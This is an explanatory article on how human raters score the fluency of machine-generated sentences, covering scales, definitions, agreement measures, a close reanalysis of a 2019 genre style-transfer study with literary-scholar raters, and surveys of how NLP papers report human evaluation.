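# Human Fluency Ratings of Machine-Generated Sentences: Raters, Scales and Closeness to the Source

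## What a fluency rating is and how the task is set up

A fluency rating is a person's score for how well-formed and natural a piece of text sounds. Researchers collect these ratings to judge computer systems that translate, summarise, answer questions or reword sentences. Usually, people read a sample of outputs one at a time and rate each on a short numbered scale, most often from 1 to 5. The researchers then average the ratings for each system, and the system with the highest average counts as the most fluent.

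Language models now do much of this marking in place of people. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2025 papers, 46% used a language model as judge and 43% used human evaluation. Models are a poor substitute for people in judging fluency. In the studies the team checked by hand, the median correlation between model and human scores was around 0.4 or lower, where 1 means the two move together perfectly. Researchers still check model scores against human scores, so weaknesses in the human scores matter.

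### Three marks for one sentence

Style transfer means rewriting a sentence in another style while keeping its content. *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Gotta see both sides of the story", which becomes "You have to consider both sides of the story" in a formal style. The informal version is the source sentence, which the system receives. Other systems turn modern English into Shakespearean English, or a positive review into a negative one. For *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation*, Gero, Kedzie and colleagues (2019) converted sentences between the styles of gothic novels, philosophy books and pulp science fiction, and asked experts in English literature to rate the results.

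Raters usually mark a rewritten sentence on three criteria. Style fidelity is how well the output matches the requested style. Meaning preservation, which translation researchers call accuracy or adequacy, is how much of the source's content the output keeps. Fluency is how well-formed and natural the output is, regardless of whether it is true, faithful to the source or in the right style. An output can do well on one criterion and badly on another. If the source is about considering both sides of a story, "You have to consider both sides of the river" is fluent and formal but loses the meaning, while "One must to consider both side of story" keeps the meaning but is hard to call fluent.

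Meaning preservation means different things in different tasks. A system that turns "The screen is just the right size" into "The screen is too small" has to change the meaning, so raters can only judge whether the sentence is still about the screen. Briakou and colleagues thought fluency was the criterion most likely to carry over from one kind of style transfer to another, but the papers they reviewed used at least five names for it, including grammaticality, naturalness and "gibberish language".

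### What raters take fluency to mean

Researchers have used "fluency" to mean different things. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, read 165 papers from two decades of text-generation conferences and worked out what the raters in each had actually judged. The papers that reported "fluency" fell into 15 groups, each with a different understanding of the term. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, compared three published uses of the term. One team gave little more than the word itself, another meant that a sentence was grammatical and syntactically well-formed, and the third meant that it followed the grammar and made logical sense. Belz and colleagues concluded that no two of the three teams had measured the same thing.

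Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, asked whether a native speaker could have written the sentence, considering the target style, rather than asking about its grammar. Ease of reading is another common criterion. The rating guidelines in *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a set of test questions for language models, define fluent text as easy to read and free of awkward phrasing that suggests a machine or a non-native speaker wrote it.

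The earlier example, "Gotta see both sides of the story", has no subject, and "gotta" is not standard written English, so a rater who checks for grammar will take off a point or two. A rater who asks whether a native speaker could have written it in an informal style will give it full marks, and both will have read the sentence correctly. This difference is a practical problem in style transfer, because some systems are meant to make text informal, and a strict grammatical definition of fluency counts their successes as faults.

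Machine translation researchers almost never told raters what fluency meant, according to *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a study of how to grade written explanations. In 2007, for example, Callison-Burch and colleagues simply asked, "how do you judge the fluency of this translation?" *Rubrik's Cube* considered fluency for its own grading criteria but dropped it because a recent definition overlapped with both grammaticality and conciseness.

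Howcroft and colleagues chose to keep the term "fluency" but narrow it. They define a fluent text as one that flows well and does not read as a string of unconnected parts. They separately define grammaticality as freedom from grammatical errors, naturalness as the likelihood that a native speaker would use the wording in that situation, and readability as ease of reading without having to look back. Few rating tasks separate these criteria so finely. The same survey found fifty questions to raters that combined two or more criteria, and four of these questions paired fluency with grammaticality. A single score for such a question doesn't show which criterion affected the rating.

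### Running a rating task

In *LingGen*, Elgaar and Amiri (2024) published a complete fluency task that is small enough to follow from start to finish. They used it to compare their system, also called LingGen, with three rival systems. LingGen writes text to match numerical targets, such as sentence length or number of sophisticated words.

Elgaar and Amiri first drew 40 sets of targets at random from the 2,000 in their test data and collected the text that each of four systems had written for each set, 160 texts in all. They used the same 40 sets for every system because a system with easier sets could have received a higher average. In style transfer, the items begin with source sentences. Lai and colleagues picked 80 of them, collected a rewrite of each from eight systems, 640 outputs in all, and added one human-written version per source. A human-written sentence that people rate for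 comparison with system output is called a reference sentence. Its rating gives a rough idea of how these raters score competent human writing on this scale.

In their instructions, Elgaar and Amiri told raters that fluent text reads smoothly and naturally, with correct grammar and logical flow, and asked them to ignore factual correctness, content quality and completeness. Raters who had to reread a text or correct it mentally were to choose the lower score. A text with perfect grammar but flawed logic could get no more than 3, so "The empty glass was full of water" would get at most 3 in this task but 5 in one that asked only about grammar. Good instructions also address quirks of the material. *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025), a study of systems that turn a formal notation for meaning into ordinary sentences, included some transcribed speech, and a note asked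 raters not to mark it down for ellipses and dashes.

Labels on the scale points define what a 2 or a 4 means. Elgaar and Amiri labeled all five points, from "Not fluent at all" to "Perfectly fluent", and wrote an example for each about a woman who goes for a walk in the park after work. The example for 5 has no errors. In the example for 4, she takes a walk "for enjoying the weather". The verbs lose their endings in the example for 3, and the sentence breaks into fragments in the example for 2. The example for 1 is "Work finish she park walking nice it weather the." Such examples help with calibration, in which raters settle what each point means. Without them, one rater may well give a 3 to a sentence that another would give a 4.

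A scale like this is ordinal, meaning that its points have an order but the steps between them may not be equal. In the park examples, going from 5 to 4 adds one clumsy phrase, while going from 2 to 1 makes the sentence impossible to understand. Lai and colleagues instead used a continuous scale from 0 to 100, partly because researchers can rescale each person's scores on it to even out differences between harsh and lenient raters.

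The order in which raters see outputs and questions can also affect their scores. A careful study shuffles the outputs so that raters cannot guess which system wrote each one and so that fatigue does not affect one system more than the others. In *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation*, raters scored fluency from 1 to 4 before seeing any reference sentence, then scored adequacy against the reference. That order makes sense because a garbled sentence is easier to read when the rater already knows what it should mean.

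Crowd workers are people recruited online for short paid tasks, usually without relevant training. Expert raters are trained in a relevant field, for instance as literary scholars, language teachers or translators. Many studies use raters who fit neither description. Elgaar and Amiri used two members of their own institution, who both rated every text. Lai and colleagues recruited eight highly proficient English speakers and divided the work into four surveys, with two people on each. Dividing the work can make the comparison between systems unfair if one pair is stricter than another. The risk was small here because each survey contained outputs from all eight systems, so a strict pair would have marked them all down.

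The last step is to average the marks. Elgaar and Amiri collected two marks per text on 40 texts per system, so each final score is the mean of 80 marks. LingGen got 4.60, and the three rivals got 4.20, 3.80 and 3.73. Averaging treats the steps of an ordinal scale as equal, and it hides disagreement, since a 5 and a 1 have the same mean as two 3s. The two raters disagreed considerably, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. LingGen may well be the most fluent of the four, but the evidence for its 0.4-point lead is weak because both raters came from its developers' own institution and often disagreed with each other.

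### Picking the better of two

In a pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better of two texts instead of scoring each one. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), a study of training language models for languages with little data, uses this method to judge fluency. Under its instructions, raters read the prompt for context, read both responses in full, note the fluency problems in each while ignoring accuracy and relevance, and weigh how serious and frequent the problems are. They then answer A, B or "equally fluent", and even small differences should influence the choice.

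With pairwise comparison, raters have no scale to calibrate. A rater who can't say whether a sentence deserves a 3 or a 4 can often say which of two sentences reads better. But the result is only relative, since A may beat B when both are excellent or when both are close to gibberish. The workload also grows quickly with the number of systems. Eight systems form 28 pairs, so comparing every pair on Lai and colleagues' 80 source sentences would take each rater 2,240 judgements, while scoring every output once takes 640.

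### Measuring whether raters agree

Kappa, in the form that Elgaar and Amiri used, compares two raters. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of them. It compares how far raters differ on the same sentence with how far any two marks in the whole data set differ, whichever sentences they belong to:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance. Suppose three raters mark four sentences from 1 to 5. The last column shows the sum of the squared differences between each pair of raters' marks.

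| Sentence | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |

The squared gaps add up to 8 over 12 pairs of marks, so the observed disagreement is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. The chance figure uses all 66 possible pairs of the 12 marks in the table. Their squared gaps add up to 264, an average of 4. So alpha is 1 − 0.67 ÷ 4, or about 0.83. These raters never agree completely, but their differences are small compared with the differences between the sentences.

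If the same three people rate four much better sentences, and two of them mark each sentence 5 while the other marks it 4, the observed disagreement is still 0.67. But the whole data set now holds only 4s and 5s, so the average squared gap between any two marks falls to 0.48, and alpha drops to about −0.38, which is worse than chance. Alpha drops only because the sentences now vary less in quality.

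A low alpha can mean that the raters disagreed, or that the sentences differed little in fluency. Current systems make the second more likely. In *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024) had people rate English rewrites by six systems from 1 to 5, and every average for fluency fell between 4.60 and 4.92. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, because real differences are hidden when nearly everything gets full marks. Yang and colleagues report that the use of fluency as a criterion in dialogue research has fallen sharply, and think the likely reason is that modern models are so much more fluent.

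The squared gap in the example assumes equal steps between the points. For a strictly ordinal scale, alpha has a version that measures the gap between two points by how many of the marks lie between them. Howcroft and colleagues used another version, for sets of labels, to check how consistently they themselves read the papers in their field. The five of them who agreed best reached 0.64 on the type of rating scale a paper had used and 0.25 on the quality it had measured. It is hard to expect more agreement about what a score measures from raters who are given only the word "fluency" than from these specialists, who had written guidelines and the paper in front of them.

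### Four choices behind the score

Two teams could follow all of these steps with the same sentences and still publish different numbers, because the results depend partly on how they set up the task. Each team chooses how many points the scale has, what the labels mean, and whether to use a scale at all or ask for pairwise comparisons. It chooses the raters, and a crowd worker and a literary scholar may not find the same things awkward. It also chooses which comparison sentences the raters see, and including human-written references may make a machine's sentence look worse or shift the whole scale. Finally, the fluency question does not mention the source sentence, so a system that returned "Gotta see both sides of the story" untouched would have rewritten nothing, but a rater who accepts informal English should still give it a 5.

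## Three literary scholars rate rewritten sentences

In 2019, Katy Gero, Chris Kedzie, Jonathan Reeve and Lydia Chilton, all at Columbia University, published a study of two genre-rewriting systems they had built, with ratings from three scholars of English literature. The study is small enough for a reader to check every figure, and it illustrates many of the difficulties with fluency ratings.

Both systems are outdated small recurrent networks, which write a sentence one word at a time while keeping a running summary of the words so far. They learned English only from the genre texts, about 540,000 sentences, whereas a current language model starts from a vastly larger body of general writing. Gero and colleagues expected that starting from such a model would make every output more fluent. The two systems' scores therefore don't show what current systems can do, but the raters' difficulties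 have come up again in studies of much newer systems.

### The genres and the two systems

The gothic novels and philosophy books came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of old books, and the pulp science fiction came from scanned magazines in the Internet Archive.

Before building anything, the team checked that the genres differ in more than subject matter. They trained several classifiers to guess a sentence's genre, each with different words hidden. A classifier given everything except proper nouns was right 86% of the time, where guessing would give about 33%. One given only the nouns, verbs and adjectives got 80%. One given everything else, including pronouns, prepositions and punctuation, with a grammatical tag in place of each noun, verb and adjective, got 75%. Scholars in stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, have long used counts of small words like pronouns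 and prepositions to work out who wrote disputed texts.

The team's main system, StyleEQ, depends on those counts. For each source sentence, a program counts 17 features. Thirteen come from word lists, such as first-person pronouns, conjunctions, negations and punctuation marks, and four come from a grammatical analysis, such as the number of subordinate clauses. The program then deletes every word on the lists. For example, it reduces "The vampires were hunting in outer space" to "vampires hunting outer space" and records that the sentence had a determiner, a helper verb and a preposition. During training, the network learns to rebuild the full sentence from the remaining words and the counts. A sentence rebuilt in its own genre is called a reconstructed sentence.

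To transfer a sentence, StyleEQ keeps its content words but replaces its counts with those of a real sentence from the requested genre. The real sentence must have the same number of words, proper nouns, nouns, verbs and adjectives as the source. For each source, Gero and colleagues took counts from 16 such sentences and produced 16 candidate outputs.

The second system, the baseline, receives the same content words but no counts. It has a single setting for genre, which the team switches from, say, gothic to philosophy, and the network fills in the small words it has learned to predict. Neither system sees the whole source sentence, so neither can literally copy it, but the baseline can put the original small words back.

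### The fluency marks

The three raters were PhD candidates in English literature who had passed qualifying exams that required them to identify the genre and era of literary texts. They scored each sentence from 0 (incoherent) to 5 (a well-written human sentence). The team described only these two scores, so the raters had to decide for themselves what a 2 or a 3 meant. A score of 5 also required more than fluency, since a sentence can be natural without being well written, and literary scholars may be strict about the difference.

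The raters scored reference sentences (here, the original sentences from the three genres) and the reconstructed and transferred sentences from both systems. Gero and colleagues report each rater's average. The last column is the mean of the three averages.

| Sentence type | System | A1 | A2 | A3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | none | 4.94 | 4.47 | 4.82 | 4.74 |
| Reconstructed | Baseline | 3.48 | 3.09 | 4.13 | 3.57 |
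| Reconstructed | StyleEQ | 3.60 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| Transferred | Baseline | 3.36 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 3.61 |
| Transferred | StyleEQ | 3.22 | 3.86 | 3.00 | 3.36 |

Every rater rated the human sentences higher than both systems' output, usually by more than half a point. The human sentences still scored below 5. Some may have contained errors from the scanning of the pulp magazines, and others may have been dull.

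All three raters scored the baseline above StyleEQ on transferred sentences, by 0.14 for A1, 0.31 for A2 and 0.30 for A3, an average of 0.25. On reconstructed sentences the baseline's average lead was only 0.07, and A1 preferred StyleEQ.

The lead on transferred sentences is some evidence of better fluency, because the same people scored both systems. But if the systems were equally fluent and each rater's preference were a coin toss, all three would still prefer the same system one time in four. The lead is also small, at 0.25 points on a scale from 0 to 5.

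Readers cannot test the lead properly, because Gero and colleagues do not report how many sentences each rater scored for fluency, how widely the scores varied or how well the raters agreed. If raters gave only whole numbers, A1 must have scored at least 16 reference sentences to average 4.94, because one lost point among 15 would lower the average to 4.93.

The missing count matters a lot. Suppose each system's scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If each rater scored 90 sentences per system, luck alone would typically put the two averages about 0.18 apart, so a gap of 0.3 would be some evidence of a real difference, but a gap of 0.14 would not. With 20 sentences per system, luck would typically produce a gap of about 0.38, which is larger than any of the three leads.

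### Raters A2 and A3

A2 and A3 agree about which system is better but not about much else. A2 scored transferred sentences about a point higher than reconstructed ones, while A3 scored them almost a point lower.

| Rater | Baseline's lead, reconstructed | Baseline's lead, transferred | Transferred minus reconstructed, baseline | Transferred minus reconstructed, StyleEQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | −0.12 | +0.14 | −0.12 | −0.38 |
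| A2 | +0.16 | +0.31 | +1.08 | +0.93 |
| A3 | +0.17 | +0.30 | −0.83 | −0.96 |
| Mean | +0.07 | +0.25 | +0.04 | −0.14 |

The baseline's mean rating barely changed when sentences were moved to another genre, and StyleEQ's fell slightly. But the baseline's change of 0.04 is a poor guide to how a typical reader would respond, because one rater's increase of more than a point nearly cancelled another's decrease of almost a point.

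One explanation is taste. A2 may have enjoyed the strange phrasing of some transferred sentences, while A3 found it irritating. This is less convincing because the same networks wrote both types of sentence and made similar mistakes in both.

The raters may also have scored different sentences; Gero and colleagues do not say. If each rater had a small separate set, and A2's happened to contain easy sources for transfer and hard ones for reconstruction, both systems' scores would have risen or fallen together, as they do in the table.

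The third possibility is that A2's and A3's figures for transferred sentences were put in each other's columns by mistake. Swapping them back would make A2's scores for the four kinds of machine output 3.09, 2.93, 3.30 and 3.00, and A3's 4.13, 3.96, 4.17 and 3.86. Each rater would then be consistent across both types of sentence. A2, who gave the human sentences the lowest average, would also be the strictest of the three on machine output. This consistency doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

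The published table is not enough to settle the question. Gero and colleagues' preprint and conference paper give the same figures, and the description of the team's public repository, *Code for Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation*, lists code, texts and trained models but no human ratings. Such a slip would not change the baseline's average lead, because both systems' scores would move together, but it would change any conclusion about how individual raters behaved or whether they agreed.

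### Why the baseline scored higher

Gero and colleagues give two reasons for the baseline's lead. The baseline has more freedom in building its sentence, while StyleEQ has to follow its counts and sometimes cannot fit them into a natural sentence. They also found on inspection that the baseline often rebuilt the source even when they had asked for another genre. They picked the examples by hand from the candidate outputs.

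| Source sentence | Requested genre | Baseline | StyleEQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Her face had turned beet red." (science fiction) | Gothic | "her face had turned, and, with a modesty of red." | "her face had turned to me, the realization red." |
| The same | Philosophy | "his face had turned, and, with a modesty of red." | "in the face, had turned–that was, the realization red." |
| "a little while, and all this will appear a dream." (gothic) | Science fiction | "a little while all it would appear in a dream." | "he wasn't a little while all he could appear in the dream." |

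The last row shows the problem with the counts. StyleEQ had apparently taken its counts from a sentence with two male pronouns and a negation, so it put "he" twice and "wasn't" once into a sentence that mentions no man. The baseline only dropped the "and" and changed a few small words. With a philosophical sentence about "the desire for exclusive markets", the baseline wrote "the desire of the exclusive markets were" and changed nothing else, whether the target style was science fiction or gothic. StyleEQ's gothic version begins "i am a desire of your exclusive markets".

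StyleEQ had trouble matching the counts even when the team changed only one. It produced the new number of conjunctions 94% of the time but the new number of subordinate clauses only 24% of the time. For every feature the team tried, the other counts stayed the same in fewer than a quarter of the outputs. Adding a pronoun usually means changing something else in the sentence as well, and StyleEQ had to do this with all 17 counts fixed in advance.

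The examples also show that the baseline was not always close to the source. "His face had turned, and, with a modesty of red" changes the woman into a man and is not fluent either. Gero and colleagues do not say what share of the baseline's outputs nearly matched the source, but their BLEU scores suggest that it was well below 100%. BLEU measures the overlap in short runs of words, here between each system's reconstructed sentences and the originals, on a scale from 0 to 100. The baseline got 25 and StyleEQ 30. By comparison, Carlson, Riddell and Rockmore (2018), in *Evaluating prose style transfer with the Bible*, got about 41 for two different translations, the King James Version and the World English Bible. BLEU scores from different texts are only loosely comparable, but a system that usually returned its source would have scored far above 25.

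Closeness to the source alone does not easily explain these ratings. StyleEQ's reconstructed sentences were closer to the originals than the baseline's, yet their average fluency rating was slightly lower. StyleEQ fell further behind when it had to use counts from an unrelated sentence, which supports the team's point about awkward constraints at least as much as their point about returning the source. The wider argument about fluency and closeness needs evidence from many more systems than these two.

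### What the classifier scores measure

An automatic test gives the best evidence that the baseline hardly responded to the requested genre. Gero and colleagues ran the outputs through the classifier that takes no nouns, verbs or adjectives as input, and counted how often it predicted the requested genre. They scored all 16 candidates, then only the candidate that the system ranked highest, and then only the candidate that the classifier rated most typical of the requested genre.

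| Which candidates the team scored | Baseline | StyleEQ |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | .424 | .413 |
| The system's own top choice | .429 | .382 |
| The classifier's favourite of the 16 | .493 | .841 |

The 84% in the paper's abstract comes from the bottom row, where the classifier chooses the sentence and then grades it. Without this selection, StyleEQ does slightly worse than the baseline. A system that wrote 16 independent sentences in random genres would have less than a 1% chance of missing the requested genre every time. A high score in the bottom row therefore shows that a system's outputs vary, not that it can write in a genre on demand.

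The baseline's outputs hardly varied. When the team asked it for a different genre, its score in each of the six possible directions was the same to three decimal places under all three methods (.483 for gothic to science fiction, for example). Using the classifier to choose among 16 candidates did not raise these scores, as happens when the candidates are nearly the same sentence. The baseline's rise from .424 to .493 came entirely from reconstructions within a genre.

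The baseline used its most probable wording, so its sentences were fairly fluent but barely changed with the genre setting. StyleEQ took its instructions from a different real sentence each time, so its sentences were more varied but sometimes nonsensical. The baseline scored higher on fluency, but the fluency ratings don't reflect that it barely did the task.

### Naming the genre

In a separate task, the same three scholars named the genre of sentences. They each began with 90 original sentences and got 80%, 88% and 80% right. Gero and colleagues treated these figures as the highest accuracy to expect on rewritten sentences. The classifier that saw nearly the whole sentence got a similar 86%.

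Each scholar then judged 180 transferred sentences, half from each system, in random order and without knowing which system had written which. For one question, they picked from all three genres. For the other, they were told the source's genre and picked which of the remaining two the system had aimed for.

| Rater | Three choices, baseline | Three choices, StyleEQ | Two choices, baseline | Two choices, StyleEQ |
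|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 21% | 24% | 57% | 54% |
| A2 | 17% | 20% | 51% | 51% |
| A3 | 17% | 17% | 58% | 48% |

The scholars chose among three genres and were right about 19% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. To score so far below chance, they must have been following a clue that pointed away from the requested genre, probably the subject matter, which still belonged to the original genre. If they named the original genre for about 60% of the sentences and split the rest evenly between the other two, they would have been right about 20% of the time. Gero and colleagues do not report which wrong answers the scholars gave, so this explanation is an inference.

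The question with two choices is a cleaner test of style. Once the scholars knew that a sentence came from a gothic novel, its castles and vampires gave no clue to whether the system had aimed for philosophy or science fiction, so they had only the small words to go on. The average score was 53%, where guessing gives 50%. With 90 sentences per system, someone who guessed every time would usually score between 40% and 60%, and all six scores fall inside that range. The baseline did slightly better with two choices and StyleEQ slightly better with three, but neither difference is large enough to mean much.

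### Vampires in space

When the team discussed the task with them, the scholars said they had reacted immediately to key words and had taken any mention of space to mean science fiction. Gero and colleagues named this the "vampires in space" problem. However well a system rewrites a gothic sentence as science fiction, readers cannot ignore the vampire still in it.

They trace the problem to the link between style and content in real books. The number of personal pronouns in a text partly reflects how many characters it has and how it treats them. Prepositions of position, such as "above" and "down", are common in descriptions of places. A system that keeps the content of one genre but uses the word counts of another combines features that seldom occur together, and the authors call the results "Frankenstein sentences".

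The scholars distinguished human sentences from machine sentences on the fluency scale, and they recognised the genre of an original sentence at least four times out of five. Their exams had tested these skills. A student placing an unfamiliar passage uses its plot, objects and names along with its syntax, and has no reason to ignore any of them. This training does not prepare a rater to judge style separately from content.

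It is less clear whether the scholars failed to recognise style or the sentences had too little of it. Gero and colleagues contrast the scholars' low scores with the classifier's high ones and conclude that "people are not blind to content". But the classifier scored high only on the candidates it had picked itself, and the team does not say which of the 16 candidates the scholars saw. If they saw each system's own top choice, the classifier would have recognised the requested genre only about 40% of the time, and perhaps there was little for anyone to notice. It would have helped to test the scholars on human-written material, such as a gothic story written by a good parodist in the manner of a philosopher. If they had recognised the manner there, their low scores could have been attributed to the systems.

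The mismatch may have affected the fluency scores too. The bottom of the scale was "incoherent", and a sentence whose subject doesn't fit its phrasing can feel incoherent even when its grammar is sound. StyleEQ's transferred sentences had more of this mismatch than the baseline's, because StyleEQ changed more. A rater can't easily tell how much of a low score came from bad grammar and how much from the mismatch, and nobody asked these raters to try.

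### Styles that share their content

Gero and colleagues suggest testing on texts that differ in style but not in content. They propose genres whose subject stays the same while the language changes over time, different authors within one genre, and parodies.

Carlson and colleagues had already collected 34 English versions of the Bible, from the archaic King James Version to the Bible in Basic English, which uses a very small vocabulary. Verse numbers match more than 31,000 passages across the versions, so a researcher can find the same content in dozens of styles. A rater who sees a verse in two versions cannot use the topic to tell them apart.

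Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, used Bible translations to measure how much a classifier relies on content. They trained a program to tell two translations apart, using different passages from each. It got 94.9% right when the test passages were divided between the translations in the same way, but only 55.3%, close to chance, when both translations supplied the same passages. It had mostly learned which passages went with which translation. A program trained on shared passages got about 87% on the same test, and stayed between 86% and 89% however the passages were arranged. The translations could therefore be told apart by style, but the program learned to do so only when content didn't help. The literary scholars may likewise have relied on content because it was a good clue and they had no reason to look for another.

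People can also do this kind of task, at least for some styles. Wegmann and Nguyen (2021), in *Does It Capture STEL?*, cite the 2019 study as evidence that style and content go together, and they built a test that holds content fixed. Crowd workers saw a formal and an informal version of one sentence, then a formal and an informal version of another, and matched them by style. One pair was "Are you one of their fans?" and "r u a fan of them or something?" Five native speakers judged each item, and the majority was right on 822 of 918 items, or 90%, where guessing would give 50%. For simple against complex wording, the majority was right on 815 of 1,195, or 68%. Some of those items had no clear answer, because moving a phrase to the front of a sentence can make it look simpler to one reader and more complex to another.

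These results support the remedy, but formality is an easy case because spellings like "r u" are obviously informal. Literary genre is harder, partly because some genres are defined largely by their content. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used a book that looks ideal for the purpose, Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 ways. They had GPT-4, then a leading language model, write its own versions of 30 of these, and asked 556 people which version better matched each named style. When participants didn't know who had written each version, they chose GPT-4's 55% of the time.

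For the science fiction version, GPT-4 turned the bus into a shuttle and the overcoat into a "space jacket". Queneau's version, which was similar but more inventive, had a Martian and a flying saucer. The 30 people who judged this pair without author labels split evenly. Both versions moved the story into space, since a quarrel on an ordinary bus would hardly have counted as science fiction. In the 2019 study, the systems had kept the vampires and changed the small words around them. Holding content fixed works well for testing formality or the language of different centuries, but in a genre whose readers expect spaceships, it removes much of what they mean by "style".

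Using different authors within one tradition may be the most promising of the three suggestions, and researchers are now pursuing it. *AuthorMix* (Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) rewrites sentences from Project Gutenberg in the style of a particular author. Its training method is based on StyleEQ's. A language model paraphrases each passage into neutral wording, and a second model learns to rebuild the original from the paraphrase. In one source sentence a man says "I will" and "instantly went off through a gate". In the version for one target author he "darted off through the gate", and in the version for another he "strode through the gate". Both rewrites are ordinary, well-formed English, unlike "the realization red". Fluency is still not guaranteed, though. Given a sentence about wanting to tell everyone something, a rival system in the same comparison wrote "tell you all" five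 times in a row.

Raters still struggle to judge style when the targets are individual writers or groups of writers. For *Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization* (2024), raters saw three examples in the source style and three in the target style, then said which style a rewrite was in. The test used English by writers with different native languages. No two of the four systems differed significantly in style, and the paper describes the task as very difficult for people. Raters for *HyperStyler* (2026) had the easier task of saying whether the rewrite or the untouched source sounded more like the target author. The seven systems scored from 0.44 to 0.61, with GPT-5.4 at 0.47. If 0.5 means that raters chose the source as often as the rewrite, most of these systems were close to chance. HyperStyler's 0.61 was significantly higher than GPT-5.4's score, so raters did detect some difference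 in style. As in 2019, a score near 0.5 could mean either that the rewrite had hardly changed the style or that raters could not hear the difference.

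## How published studies collect fluency ratings, and whether the results repeat

Omissions like those in the 2019 study are common. Many papers don't report how many ratings were collected, how well the raters agreed or even who the raters were, so another team can't easily run the same test to check the result.

### Style transfer papers up to 2021

Briakou and colleagues reviewed 97 papers on style transfer, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and recorded how the systems were tested. In 69 of the papers, the researchers used human raters. Of those 69, 31 (45%) don't make clear who the raters were, describing them only with a phrase such as "human judges" or "independent annotators". The raters were crowd workers in 26 papers, and in the remaining 12 they were people such as linguistics graduates, or the researchers themselves.

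In 45 papers, people scored the fluency of each output separately, and in six they compared outputs. The 45 papers used eleven different rating scales, which the table groups by number of points.

| Points on the fluency scale | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 |
| Not stated | 2 |

Five-point scales are the usual choice, but these 27 papers do not all number the points the same way. The scale runs from 1 to 5 in 26 of them and from 0 to 4 in the other, so a 4 is the second-best mark in 26 papers and the best in one. The raters also answered differently worded questions, because the papers used several names for fluency. More than half of the teams that measured fluency cited no earlier study as the model for their method.

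Researchers reported a measure of agreement in only 20% of the papers and released the individual ratings in only four. Without those ratings, readers cannot calculate agreement themselves or check whether one unusual rater produced the result. Most teams rated about 100 outputs per system, but in 42% of the evaluations they did not make clear how many people rated each output. Of the teams that used crowd workers, only 31% described any quality check, such as a qualifying test.

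Style transfer researchers are no more careless than others who study text generation. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) reviewed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The raters judged stories, puns, metaphors, paraphrases and restyled sentences. Fluency or grammaticality was the most common criterion, used in 19 papers.

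Researchers used a five-point scale in 24 of the 45 papers. In 19 of those, they labeled only the ends, with words such as "lowest" and "highest", much as Gero and colleagues had done, and in the other five they labeled every point. Researchers usually had three workers rate each of 100 texts, but 14 papers don't give the number of raters. In 32 papers, the researchers listed no qualifications for workers. In only 11 did they mention limiting the task to English-speaking countries or testing the workers' English, although every text was in English.

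### Reporting since then

Both reviews cover papers from 2021 or earlier. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) looked at 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025, which contained 2,667 tasks for human raters or labelers. That is too many to read by hand, so they had a language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, look for 26 details about each task. They first tested the model on 41 papers that people had also coded. Its agreement with the human consensus had an alpha of 0.61, compared with 0.59 between pairs of people working separately.

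| Detail | Tasks for which researchers gave it |
|---|---|
| How they recruited the raters | 90.4% |
| Raters' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Written guidelines | 34.1% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Training | 18.7% |

Researchers now nearly always say something about where their raters came from, whereas in 45% of style transfer evaluations the raters could not be identified. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered the whole field and found their papers by searching for terms such as "human evaluation". Researchers who mention human evaluation in a title or abstract probably describe it more fully than others do, so the true reporting rates may be lower. Raters need to know a language well to judge whether a sentence sounds natural, but in three out of four cases a reader can't find out whether they did.

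Kunilovskaya and colleagues also scored each task by the share of relevant details reported. The average score rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, introduced a checklist on data, annotation and ethics for authors to complete. Reporting has continued to improve since then, but more slowly. The checklist may mostly have formalized habits that were already spreading, and the researchers say they can't determine its effect from their figures.

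Researchers who collect human judgements to evaluate a system report less about recruitment, pay, training and quality checks than those who collect them to build a data set. This gap lasted throughout the eight years. Fluency ratings nearly always belong to the evaluation group. That group grew quickly after 2022, but its growth probably doesn't explain the slowdown, because the reporting scores of both groups leveled off at about the same time.

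### Running the same evaluation again

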